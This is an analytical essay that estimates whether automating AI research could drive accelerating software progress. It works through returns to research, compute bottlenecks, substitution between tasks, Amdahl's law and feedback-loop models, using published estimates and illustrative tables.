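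For the feedback loop, S should also measure how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can *run*, but the vision data measure how efficiently a system can be *trained*. These can grow at different rates. Halving a language model's size without losing quality halves the compute needed to run it, but cuts the compute needed to train it by three quarters, because a smaller model also needs less training data. If all progress were of this kind, the vision estimate of 1.4 would fall to 0.7. Eth and Davidson reply that an OpenAI study of image recognition found that efficiency doubled at almost the same rate for both, every 15 months for running and every 16 for training. They add that companies can use more efficient training to build larger, more capable models, which could help research more than extra copies would. This is a good reply for vision, but it is only indirect evidence for language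 models.

### People and chips grew together

The number of AI researchers and the computing power for their experiments have both grown. If the extra computing power caused much of the progress, attributing all of that progress to the researchers gives an r that is too high for a world in which computing power stops growing.

Ho and Whitfill tried to measure both inputs, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year (a factor of 3.7) and its staff at 0.85 (a factor of 2.3). The efficiency with which language models use training compute grew at about 1.1 (a factor of 3). To weight the two inputs, they used the company's 2024 budget, which included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. Compute's share is then 59%, or about 75% after corrections for stock paid to staff and for the kinds of spending that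 count as research. They settled on a compute share of about two thirds.

Total research input then grew at 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. If staff were the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3.

Under the Cobb-Douglas function, a 1% increase in AI researchers with no extra chips raises research effort by only a third of 1%. Progress accelerates only if a third of r exceeds 1, so r must be above 3. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates are below 3.

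A different rate of software progress would change r too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several times each year, possibly by a factor of ten or more, and that the estimates are very uncertain. Repeating the calculation for faster progress gives:

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute | A third of that, for fixed compute |
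|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 5 times | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.47 |
| 10 times | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The figures are all above 1 in the staff-only column and all below 1 in the last column. Based on these figures, how a modeller treats compute matters more than how fast software has improved.

The two-thirds weight is a strong assumption. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending measures how much a little more of it would add at the current mix of people and chips, not what would happen with a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips. Past data contain no such case, so Ho and Whitfill want experiments, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover.

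A commenter on the post doubted that this was practical and would rather study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its difficulty learning on the job. That would help predict when full automation might come, but not how much a fully automated laboratory could do without more chips.

### Would fixed compute stop the acceleration?

A Cobb-Douglas production function is fairly favourable to the idea of a software-only explosion, because extra researchers can always make up for missing chips, although at a worsening rate. A CES function has a parameter, ρ, for how well one input can replace another. When ρ is below zero, a fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on output, and extra labour eventually adds almost nothing.

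*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers the case of ρ = −0.2, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. With equal weights on labour and compute, the exact ceiling is 2^(1/0.2), or 32. Growth cannot keep accelerating once research gets close to such a ceiling, however high r is.

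The ceiling rules out a singularity but still allows a few years of progress within one year. Suppose software doubled every six months before automation, β = 1, and the unlimited supply arrived in a single day. Software would then improve 32-fold in a little over eight months, instead of the 30 months it would have taken at the old pace. By then ideas would be 32 times as hard to find, so progress would be back to its old speed and would keep slowing.

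The ceiling depends heavily on ρ. It would be about 1,000 at ρ = −0.1 and less than 6 at ρ = −0.4. The same post quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of "no good estimate of this key parameter".

A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argued that the ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by several orders of magnitude. If ρ were well below zero, whichever input was scarcer should have nearly halted progress, but that hasn't happened. The author found this "pretty compelling" as an argument against the simple formula and concluded that ρ should be closer to zero than −0.2. He thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input is experiments almost as large as the leading models, rather than computing power in general.

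That distinction also affects the main reply to the compute objection. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a system of GPT-3's size on a laptop, they could run far more experiments of that size with the chips they already have. But they may learn little about a much more capable model from experiments on a small, old kind. If useful experiments have to grow with the leading models, greater efficiency doesn't provide more of them. Ho and Whitfill cite a 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu in which compute and labour looked like substitutes when the analysis left out the need for experiments at the largest scale, and like very strong complements when it included that need.

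The record of human-led research is still useful even though progress requires large experiments. The compute for leading training runs has grown about fourfold a year, roughly as fast as OpenAI's compute spending, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford may hardly have grown. Software still improved over that period. If such experiments are the scarce input and Cobb-Douglas holds, their number was about as constant in the past as it would be with fixed chips, so the staff-only figure of 1.3 is the right one to compare with 1. If researchers and experiments are strong complements, fast progress could still end abruptly once AI researchers greatly outnumbered the experiments available.

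Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to learn more from each experiment. They could remove bugs before a run, stop it once they have the important results, and compare those results with everything already known. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so researchers can learn something about large models from small experiments. Research could also move towards prompting and tool use, which need less compute.

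However, they concede that such workarounds might slow progress, and that fixed hardware could make diminishing returns steeper. In the past, each increase in scale gave researchers a new set of easy discoveries about algorithms that work only at that scale, and these discoveries would stop if hardware were fixed.

They allow for all this by halving r. If they had divided it by three, as Cobb-Douglas with a two-thirds compute share would require, their range of 1 to 4 would have become 0.3 to 1.3. Most of that range would be below the threshold, and a forecast as high as 60% would be hard to defend.

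Training time could be a separate obstacle, because the main training phase of a leading model takes months and a better AI researcher can't contribute until it is trained. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. Davidson estimated from a simple model that retraining would make the time from full automation to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long. But gains used to shorten training can't also improve capability, so r might not stay above 1 as runs get shorter. Retraining seems more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent it, but only if r starts comfortably above 1.

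### When a headcount is the wrong measure

Even without the compute problem, counting researchers is a poor way to measure effort. Language models use "residual connections", an idea that owes a lot to work in computer vision, so a count based on language papers misses some of the research behind these models. Counting OpenAI's staff misses the academics whose work the company builds on. Ho and Whitfill expect that leaving out academics makes r too low, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than the leading companies. A broader count would then show less growth in effort for the same growth in software.

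The counts may not measure something that drives progress. For the American economy, *Estimating Idea Production* could not reject the possibility that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. In chess, the effort measure had a significant effect (p = 0.004), but it was the number of tests completed on Stockfish's testing platform, which is closer to a count of experiments than of people. The best-measured r in the table may therefore reflect the effect of adding experiments more than the effect of adding thinkers, which is what automation would do. Effort may also follow success, if people join a field because it looks promising.

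A headcount also treats ability as quantity. In the formula, I is a single number, so enough weak researchers always equal one strong one. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would achieve little. They think the error could go in either direction, because extra intelligence might help research far more than extra copies, but intelligence may also have grown more slowly than efficiency.

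By Eth and Davidson's definition, a new ability "doubles" software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. This makes the AI-driven formula consistent, but nobody can measure the unit until AI does the research, and they admit that its meaning is "murkier" before then. The r estimated from past data is therefore not quite the same quantity as the r in the forecast.

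The formula also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Under it, a large enough workforce would improve software almost instantly, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much extra effort can achieve at any moment. Ho and Whitfill think this version deals with the problem but is harder to estimate from data.

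### Returns that fall over time

The method also assumes that r stays constant from the period the data covers through full automation and beyond. It can't stay constant forever, since there must be some limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, and r is zero at that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the limit to be just above human level. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. If those figures are right, training could become at least a hundred times more efficient before it matched human learning.

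A hundredfold gain is between six and seven doublings. That leaves room for a burst of fast progress, but it doesn't show that r would stay above 1 throughout. Researchers could run out of easy ideas long before they reach physical limits. Eth and Davidson reasonably conclude that an early date for full automation makes acceleration more likely, because r would have had less time to fall.

### What r leaves out

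The ratio g/n doesn't measure how good software must be to replace a researcher, so the method can't date the start of the AI-driven regime. It also doesn't provide the stocks of compute and software available at that point. Since r is a ratio without units of time, a modeller needs those stocks to work out a starting speed and convert r into months.

In their illustrations, Eth and Davidson assume that the first doubling of software after full automation takes one month. With r = 0.7 and λ = 1, progress slows from the first day, but software still improves 32-fold in about ten months. If r is instead 1.2 but the first doubling takes six months, progress accelerates, yet the same improvement takes two years. For the first five doublings, the starting speed matters more than whether r is above or below 1.

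The starting speed depends on how many AI researchers there are and how good they are. Eth and Davidson expect that by the time AI can do all the research, the chips that trained a leading model will be able to run many millions of copies. But the first systems capable of the work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also leaves out how the starting point is reached. Its simulation begins after AI has automated AI research, with a fixed amount of compute for experiments and cognitive labour proportional to the level of software. Companies would build up both the compute and the labour during the transition, when AI is already doing part of the work.

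## How much faster does research go when only part of it is automated?

If AI can do half of the tasks in AI research, people still have to do the other half, and their pace limits how fast the research goes. How much the labour multiplier rises depends on the automated share (f), whether staff can move to the remaining tasks, and how far extra AI work can make up for scarce human work. Faster progress also requires computing power for experiments, which automating tasks doesn't provide.

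### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of staff time, 50 of them on tasks that AI learns to do instantly and for free. The project now takes 50 hours, so the same staff can finish twice as many projects a year. In general, the human time per project falls to 1 − f of what it was, and

labour multiplier = 1/(1 − f)

This is Amdahl's law again, with the remaining human work corresponding to the program steps that extra processors can't speed up. At f = 90% the multiplier is 10, and at 99% it is 100. Most of the gain comes near full automation. Automating the first 50% of the work doubles research labour, and so does going from 98% to 99%, because each halves the work left for people.

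Here f has to be a share of working hours, not a count of tasks. If AI takes over nine out of ten tasks, and the tenth fills half of everyone's working week, f is 50%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also weights research tasks by how long they take a person.

The law overstates the speedup from AI, partly because it assumes that AI work takes no time. If AI instead makes its tasks s times faster, the multiplier is 1/((1 − f) + f/s). With s = 10, the multiplier falls only from 2 to 1.8 at f = 50%, but from 100 to about 9 at f = 99%.

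The law also assumes that everyone whose tasks are automated can do the remaining ones equally well. In practice, a good programmer may be a poor judge of which experiment to run. If nobody switched tasks, and every project needed a fixed amount of each task, automating all the coding would not speed up research, because the company would still choose and interpret the same number of experiments.

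### How well one task can replace another

Fixed amounts of each task are a pessimistic assumption. A team with unlimited free coding might test ten versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to build, so that extra code replaces some human judgement. A CES function allows for this:

research labour = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here x is the amount of work that goes into a task. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines ρ as (ε − 1)/ε, where ε is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. In this section, ρ describes substitution between research tasks, and its value can differ from the one in the previous section, where it described substitution between researchers and computing power.

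Kwa (2026), a note by a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has a homely example for each extreme:

- Butter and margarine replace each other freely. This is ρ = 1, where research labour is the plain average of the work on all tasks, and unlimited work on any one task is enough to make it unlimited.
- Left and right shoes can't replace each other at all. This is the limit as ρ goes to minus infinity, where research labour equals the work on the scarcest task.

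At ρ = 0, the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas. The remaining human tasks put a ceiling on research only when ρ is below zero, and the same is true of a fixed stock of chips.

The height of that ceiling follows in a few steps. Before automation, people put one unit of work into every task, so research labour is 1. AI then does an unlimited amount of work on a share f of the tasks. An unlimited amount raised to a negative power is zero, so those tasks drop out of the average. The staff spread out over the remaining tasks, which now get 1/(1 − f) units each. The average becomes (1 − f) × (1/(1 − f))^ρ, or (1 − f)^(1−ρ), and raising it to the power 1/ρ gives

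labour multiplier = (1 − f)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

With ρ = −2, the exponent is −1.5, so automating half the tasks multiplies research labour by 2.8. As ρ goes to minus infinity, the exponent approaches −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Tadepalli proves that the same ceiling holds in a model of AI research, with ε in place of ρ.

The formula also splits into two factors: the gain from moving people to the tasks that aren't automated, 1/(1 − f), and the gain from having plenty of AI work, (1 − f)^(1/ρ). At f = 50% and ρ = −2, the first is 2 and the second is 1.4. A company that couldn't retrain its programmers for the remaining tasks would get only the 1.4, which is less than the 2 that Amdahl's law predicts.

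The ceiling on the multiplier assumes unlimited AI labour. This assumption is hard to meet, and it matters more as f rises. Tadepalli shows that research labour can never exceed the sum of human and AI labour, counted in researcher-equivalents. When f = 90% and ρ = −2, the ceiling is 32, but the multiplier is only 2 if the AI systems can do as much work as the existing staff. It is 11 with ten times as much AI labour and almost 31 with a hundred times. At f = 99% with the same ρ, a hundredfold supply gives about 101, a tenth of the ceiling of 1,000. So a company that automates most of its research tasks may run short of chips for its AI systems before it runs short of people.

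### From labour to progress

Ten times as much research labour doesn't make research ten times faster. The experiments still need computing power, which is the same as before, and researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A simple way to include both effects is

pace of research ∝ (labour^a × compute^(1−a))^λ

where a is the weight on labour and λ is the exponent from the idea production function. With compute fixed, the pace rises with labour to the power a × λ. If a is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, that exponent is 0.3. The table uses this value. It is illustrative, with unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks and staff who can move freely.

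| Automated share f | Labour multiplier, Amdahl's law | Progress multiplier, Amdahl's law | Labour multiplier, ρ = −2 | Progress multiplier, ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 2 | 32 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 4 | 1,000 | 8 |

Even when AI does 90% of the work, progress is only two to three times as fast. The low exponent also makes disagreements about ρ matter less. At f = 99%, the two labour multipliers differ by a factor of ten, but the progress multipliers differ by a factor of two.

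The exponent is uncertain. Greenblatt's more recent estimate, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is 0.55, though he finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At f = 90% under Amdahl's law, an exponent of 0.55 would make research 3.5 times as fast, and 0.7 would make it five times as fast. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, and the bottom row of the table is outside that range.

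Some AI progress also comes from larger training runs, which extra research labour doesn't speed up. Greenblatt now attributes two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to larger runs (his earlier estimate gave software two fifths). If staff work four times as fast, algorithmic research speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1, and AI progress as a whole by about 1.75. To double overall progress, staff would have to work 5.3 times as fast. They would have to work 21 times as fast if the exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.55, and 3.7 times as fast if it were 0.7.

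Kwa applies the same exponent to research alone, leaving out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs, and finds that a labour multiplier of 3.5 would double the pace. People who agree on everything about the technology can therefore disagree on when AI has "doubled progress" if they count different things as progress. Anthropic's estimate is far more cautious than either. The company reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model, based on a staff survey, and thought that doubling overall progress would take about ten times that gain. Redwood Research finds this hard to believe if the fourfold gain means that staff effectively work four times as fast, since working 40 times as fast should do much more than double progress.

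All of these multipliers describe the pace at one moment, so they leave out β.

It also matters whether automation makes researchers faster or more numerous. Someone who no longer has to write code finishes each project sooner and can use its results to choose the next one. If a hundred former programmers move into experiment design, more people are designing experiments, but more of their work overlaps. Greenblatt thinks making a workforce ten times larger is much less useful than making it ten times faster.

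### The tasks left to people

The CES model of automation comes from economics. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built it to study how AI might affect the whole economy, and then applied it to the production of ideas. In their model, people do each task until it becomes possible to automate it, and from then on a unit of capital can do what a worker did. With capital K, labour L and a general productivity term A, output is

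A × (f^(1−ρ) · K^ρ + (1 − f)^(1−ρ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

For AI research, K becomes AI labour. The second term equals ((1 − f)^((1−ρ)/ρ) × L)^ρ, so the factor in front of L in their formula is the labour multiplier derived above. Automation concentrates the same people on fewer tasks, which has the same effect as adding workers. It also spreads capital over more tasks. Output therefore rises only if each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labour.

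Aghion and his co-authors connect this with an observation that the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Farming and manufacturing became so productive that their share of the economy shrank, while services, which improved slowly, took up more of it. The Baumol effect is the tendency for activities that are essential but hard to improve to dominate costs and hold back growth. In one simulation by Aghion and his co-authors, the same fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year, until people do almost none of them. People still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive.

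The same thing can happen within AI research. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, ρ = −2, and AI labour is ten times human labour. Adding 1% more AI labour then raises research labour by 0.88%, while adding 1% more human labour raises it by only 0.12%. If AI labour grows to a hundred times human labour but AI learns no new tasks, the gain from 1% more AI labour falls to 0.07% and the gain from 1% more human labour rises to 0.93%, because the 10% of tasks that only people can do now almost entirely determine the pace.

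This is a problem for Forethought's definition of the transition, which depends on the ratio between those two effects. By that definition, the company in the example would have completed the transition when AI labour was ten times the workforce, but would be back to not having started it when AI labour was a hundred times the workforce. The automated share is a more stable measure because it doesn't fall when AI gets cheaper.

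If ideas get harder to find and some tasks still need people, a single round of automation boosts research but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. But if AI takes over a tenth of the remaining work every year, and AI labour is plentiful enough, then with ρ = −2 effective research labour grows by about 17% a year with no new hires, as each researcher works on fewer and fewer tasks.

### Weak links in the economy and in research

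In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and try to measure how much they have mattered in the United States. They estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Machines would have kept getting better at the tasks they already did, but the tasks left to people would have held the economy back more and more.

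Their calculation depends on how many tasks businesses automated each year. No statistical office records this, so they used an estimate from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation went only half as fast as the tool estimated, the smallest gap between machine and human productivity growth that fits their data drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The 87% figure depends on this estimate, though the logic of weak links doesn't. The paper is also a preliminary draft.

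They also calculate how much infinite productivity in some tasks would raise GDP. For software, about 2% of the American economy, the gain is about 2% when ε is 0.5. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, the gain is less than a fifth when ε is 0.3. These gains are small partly because the calculation keeps workers in their old jobs. In a research team where people initially did every task, automating a third of the work with ε at 0.3 gives a labour multiplier of 1.2 if nobody changes tasks, but 1.8 if the displaced staff spread over the remaining tasks.

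In their model, automation and new ideas reinforce each other, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives an example from research: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth won't speed up much until most of the weak links are gone. This fits the table, where the multipliers rise steeply only near full automation.

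ρ determines how tightly the weak links constrain AI research, and estimates of it vary widely. Jones and Tonetti use an ε of 0.3, which corresponds to ρ = −2.3. They base it on studies of how well capital replaces labour, and on the fall in computers' share of American business income since 2000 despite enormous growth in computing power. Tadepalli uses an ε of 0.61, which corresponds to ρ = −0.64. When 90% of research is automated, using that value raises the ceiling on the labour multiplier from 32 to about 370, and the table's progress multiplier from 2.8 to almost 6. Both choices rest largely on evidence about the wider economy, but a software company may be able to reorganise its work much faster than a factory or a hospital. Detailed simulations such as the AI Futures Model also require a value for ρ.

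### Why AI's share of the code overstates f

Companies often report how much of their code AI writes. This share can be close to 100% while f is far lower, because coding is only part of a researcher's job, and somebody still has to describe what the code should do and check that it does.

Suppose coding takes 50 of every 100 working hours, and AI starts writing 90% of the code. This saves 45 hours of writing but adds 15 hours of describing and checking the AI's work. The same research now takes 70 hours instead of 100, so the effective f is 30% and the labour multiplier is about 1.4. Putting 90% into Amdahl's law would give a multiplier of 10. Using the share of tasks in which staff use AI as f is even more misleading, because a task counts in full even if AI drafts only a paragraph of it.

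The *amount* of code can mislead too, because people write more code when it takes less effort. Kwa cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and argues that useful code may have grown much less. If coding took half of their time before AI, and research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, then by Amdahl's law research could at most have doubled in speed, and so could the output of useful code. An eightfold rise means that the extra code partly replaces other work, that much of it is of little use, or both.

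Kwa first assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Under Cobb-Douglas, the labour multiplier is then 8^0.5, or 2.8, and other values of ε between 0.5 and 2 change this by no more than about 3%. He also uses the eightfold rise to narrow down ε between coding and other research. If ε were 0.3, as Jones and Tonetti assume for the economy, Anthropic's staff would have to be writing code 114 times as fast as before while spending only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that ε is at least 0.5, so ρ is at least −1.

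That conclusion relies on line counts, which AI use can inflate. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a middle value in that range, and assuming AI helps less with high-stakes code, lowers Kwa's labour multiplier to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. He still thinks the multiplier was probably above 2, partly because AI also helps with work other than coding, but he notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

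### Why personal speed-ups don't add up

Surveys that ask staff how much faster AI makes them avoid the need to count lines of code, but the answers depend heavily on the question. For example, a researcher might have spent 20 hours a week thinking and 20 hours coding before AI made her coding ten times as fast. She can now do her old week's work in 22 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.8. If she keeps coding for 20 hours anyway, she writes ten times as much code. Her new week's work would have taken 220 hours without AI, so she could honestly report a speed-up of 5.5, although she has done no more thinking than before and may not need most of the code.

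Redwood Research prefers to ask for the labour multiplier as Greenblatt defined it, because it accounts for meetings, waiting and everything else that AI doesn't help with, and isn't inflated by low-value work.

Averaging individual answers adds another error. If half of a company's work goes four times as fast and the other half doesn't speed up, the average speed-up is 2.5 times, but a project that needs both halves takes 62.5% as long, so it goes only 1.6 times as fast. Faster programmers may create a longer queue for review or for chips. Two teams that each report a gain can also be counting the same saved time, if one was waiting for the other.

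People are not very good at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Their inexperience with the tools explains part of this, and AI has improved a lot since then. But in METR's 2026 survey, technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects they were more careful because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual gains. An early look at respondents' public output also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

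## Can progress sustain itself before automation is complete?

A labour multiplier doesn't show whether faster research leads to further speed-ups. Suppose an AI tool doubles a company's effective research effort overnight and never improves. Software progress speeds up that day, but ideas still get harder to find, so if the company keeps hiring at the same rate, progress gradually slows to r·n, the rate it would have had without the tool. The company keeps a fixed head start equal to the time it would have needed to double its staff, which is about ten months at OpenAI's 2022–2025 rate of hiring.

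Progress can keep accelerating only if better software also improves the AI tool researchers use, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The loop gain

Let H stand for all the research inputs that come from outside the loop, such as staff and chips. Effective research effort is then I = H · S^ε, where ε is the feedback elasticity. (The previous section also used ε for the elasticity of substitution, which is a different quantity.) With this in the idea production function,

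growth rate of S = θ · H^λ · S^(λε − β)

If H is fixed, the growth rate rises with S only when λε is larger than β. Dividing both sides by β turns this into

r · ε > 1

The product r·ε is the loop gain. With a gain of 0.5, a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. With a gain above 1, each round is larger than the one before.

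Progress can sustain itself without full automation. If r is 2, ε has to be above 0.5, and if r is 1.2, it has to be above 0.83. If r is below 1, progress can't sustain itself even when ε is 1, as in the simplest AI-driven regime.

In practice, companies keep adding people and chips. If H grows at the rate n, the growth rate g of software changes at the proportional rate λn − (β − λε)·g. As long as the gain is below 1, growth therefore settles at

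g = r·n / (1 − r·ε)

| Loop gain | Settled growth rate, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | never settles |

So AI could double the pace of progress without causing runaway growth. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same threshold of 1 from a more general model. The formula for steady growth simplifies by treating r and ε as constants, and growth takes time to reach the steady rate. If the gain went from 0 to 0.5, with λ = 1 and outside inputs growing as fast as OpenAI's staff did, the pace of progress would be 1.3 times the old one after ten months and 1.6 times after twenty.

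As AI takes over more research tasks, ε rises, and progress speeds up even if the loop gain never gets near 1. That acceleration ends when ε stops rising. So a company that sees its progress speed up for two years can't tell from the speed-up alone whether its progress has become self-sustaining.

### Why ε can fade or pass 1

The feedback elasticity, ε, depends on what better software does. If it only makes AI labour cheaper, and AI learns no new tasks, ε shrinks as AI labour grows, because the tasks left to people limit progress. In the previous section's example, where AI could do 90% of the tasks and ρ was −2, the effect of 1% more AI labour fell from 0.88% to 0.07% as AI labour grew tenfold. If r is 1.2, the loop gain falls from 1.06 to 0.08. Progress would accelerate slightly at first and then slow down, even though the AI systems kept getting cheaper.

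If better software also lets AI do more tasks, ε can exceed 1. Suppose a 10% software improvement raises the automated share of tasks from 90% to 92%. Under Amdahl's law, the labour multiplier rises from 10 to 12.5. The 10% improvement therefore produces 25% more research labour, and ε is above 2. This can happen long before full automation, but it requires AI to keep learning new tasks and enough AI labour to do them.

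### Cheaper AI labour and a wider range of tasks

Tadepalli builds a growth model around this distinction. He finds it implausible that, as the standard formula implies, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress:

- Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of a given amount of compute on tasks it can already do. It grows as a power of the technology level.
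- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The share left to people shrinks as a power of the technology level but never reaches zero.

With the number of researchers and the stock of chips for running AI systems both fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency returns and capability returns are both above 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling on research labour doubles for the same increase in effort. That ceiling is the amount of research the company could do with unlimited AI labour.

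A high value for either efficiency or capability can't make up for a low value for the other. If efficiency grows much faster than capability, AI labour becomes abundant, but the remaining human tasks limit the rate of progress. If capability grows much faster, AI can do almost everything, but the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they are the only source of extra AI researchers in the model.

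He estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07 by dividing the yearly growth of efficiency (a continuous rate of 0.92, or a factor of 2.5) by the growth of research staff (0.86). For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He estimates the capability returns at 3.45.

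Both conditions hold at these values, but the margin for efficiency is tiny. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges. The efficiency condition held in 56% of draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on the ranges he chose.

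His formula also shows how ε changes during the transition. The table gives its results for an automated share of 90%, using his baseline values and measuring ε per 1% gain in efficiency.

| AI labour compared with human labour | ε if AI learns no new tasks | ε if AI keeps learning tasks at the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 100 times | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 times | 0.31 | 2.4 |

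When AI labour is only ten times human labour, learning more tasks hardly helps, because there is little AI labour to spare for them. At a hundred times, doing so more than doubles ε, and the loop gain is about 1.6. This increase is temporary because, at the estimated rates, AI learns tasks faster than its labour grows. AI labour therefore becomes the scarce input again, ε returns to about 1, and the loop gain returns to 1.07. In this model, the feedback could be stronger in the middle of the transition than at the end.

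The capability estimate is hard to believe. A 60% cut every 131 days would remove 92% of the remaining human work each year, leaving people with less than 1% of their original work after two years. The problem is probably that professionals had to complete METR's tasks in timed attempts, which makes projects of several months impractical. The conclusion still holds after a large correction, because the capability returns are about 1.4 even at the bottom of Tadepalli's range for the distribution of task lengths.

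The efficiency estimate matters more and is less certain. Tadepalli pools four measurements of yearly efficiency growth: 1.17 from the falling price of running open models, 0.99 from language model training, 0.92 from computer vision, and 0.09 from a study that counts only improvements that work at any scale. In that study, most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help only in large training runs. The highest figure alone gives efficiency returns of 1.4, and the lowest alone gives 0.1. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

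The 0.86 in the denominator is also for staff alone. With Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.15 for staff and compute together, the efficiency returns fall to 0.8 and the condition is not met. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. He treats superhuman skill at a task, such as choosing research directions, only as extra efficiency. The model could therefore be too pessimistic if better judgement is worth more than any number of extra copies.

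### How strong is the loop today?

Tadepalli's returns describe where the loop ends up if past trends continue. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure it as it is now. They split the loop gain into three factors:

1. The returns to research, r. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so r is 1.
2. The effect of efficiency on capabilities. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. A 1% rise in effective compute adds about 0.065 points.
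3. The effect of capabilities on research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

Multiplying the second and third factors gives ε. (Their paper uses "loop gain" for ε alone.) When r is 1, the full product exceeds 1 only if each extra ECI point raises research effort by about 15%.

A rough estimate uses the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not yet clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is a compound gain of 9% per point. The loop gain is then about 0.56, which would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback, but would not cause runaway acceleration.

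Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Mythos Preview. A larger problem is that the figure describes the work of staff, while their r of 1 treats people and compute as joint inputs. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies effort by only 1.6, and the loop gain drops to 0.19.

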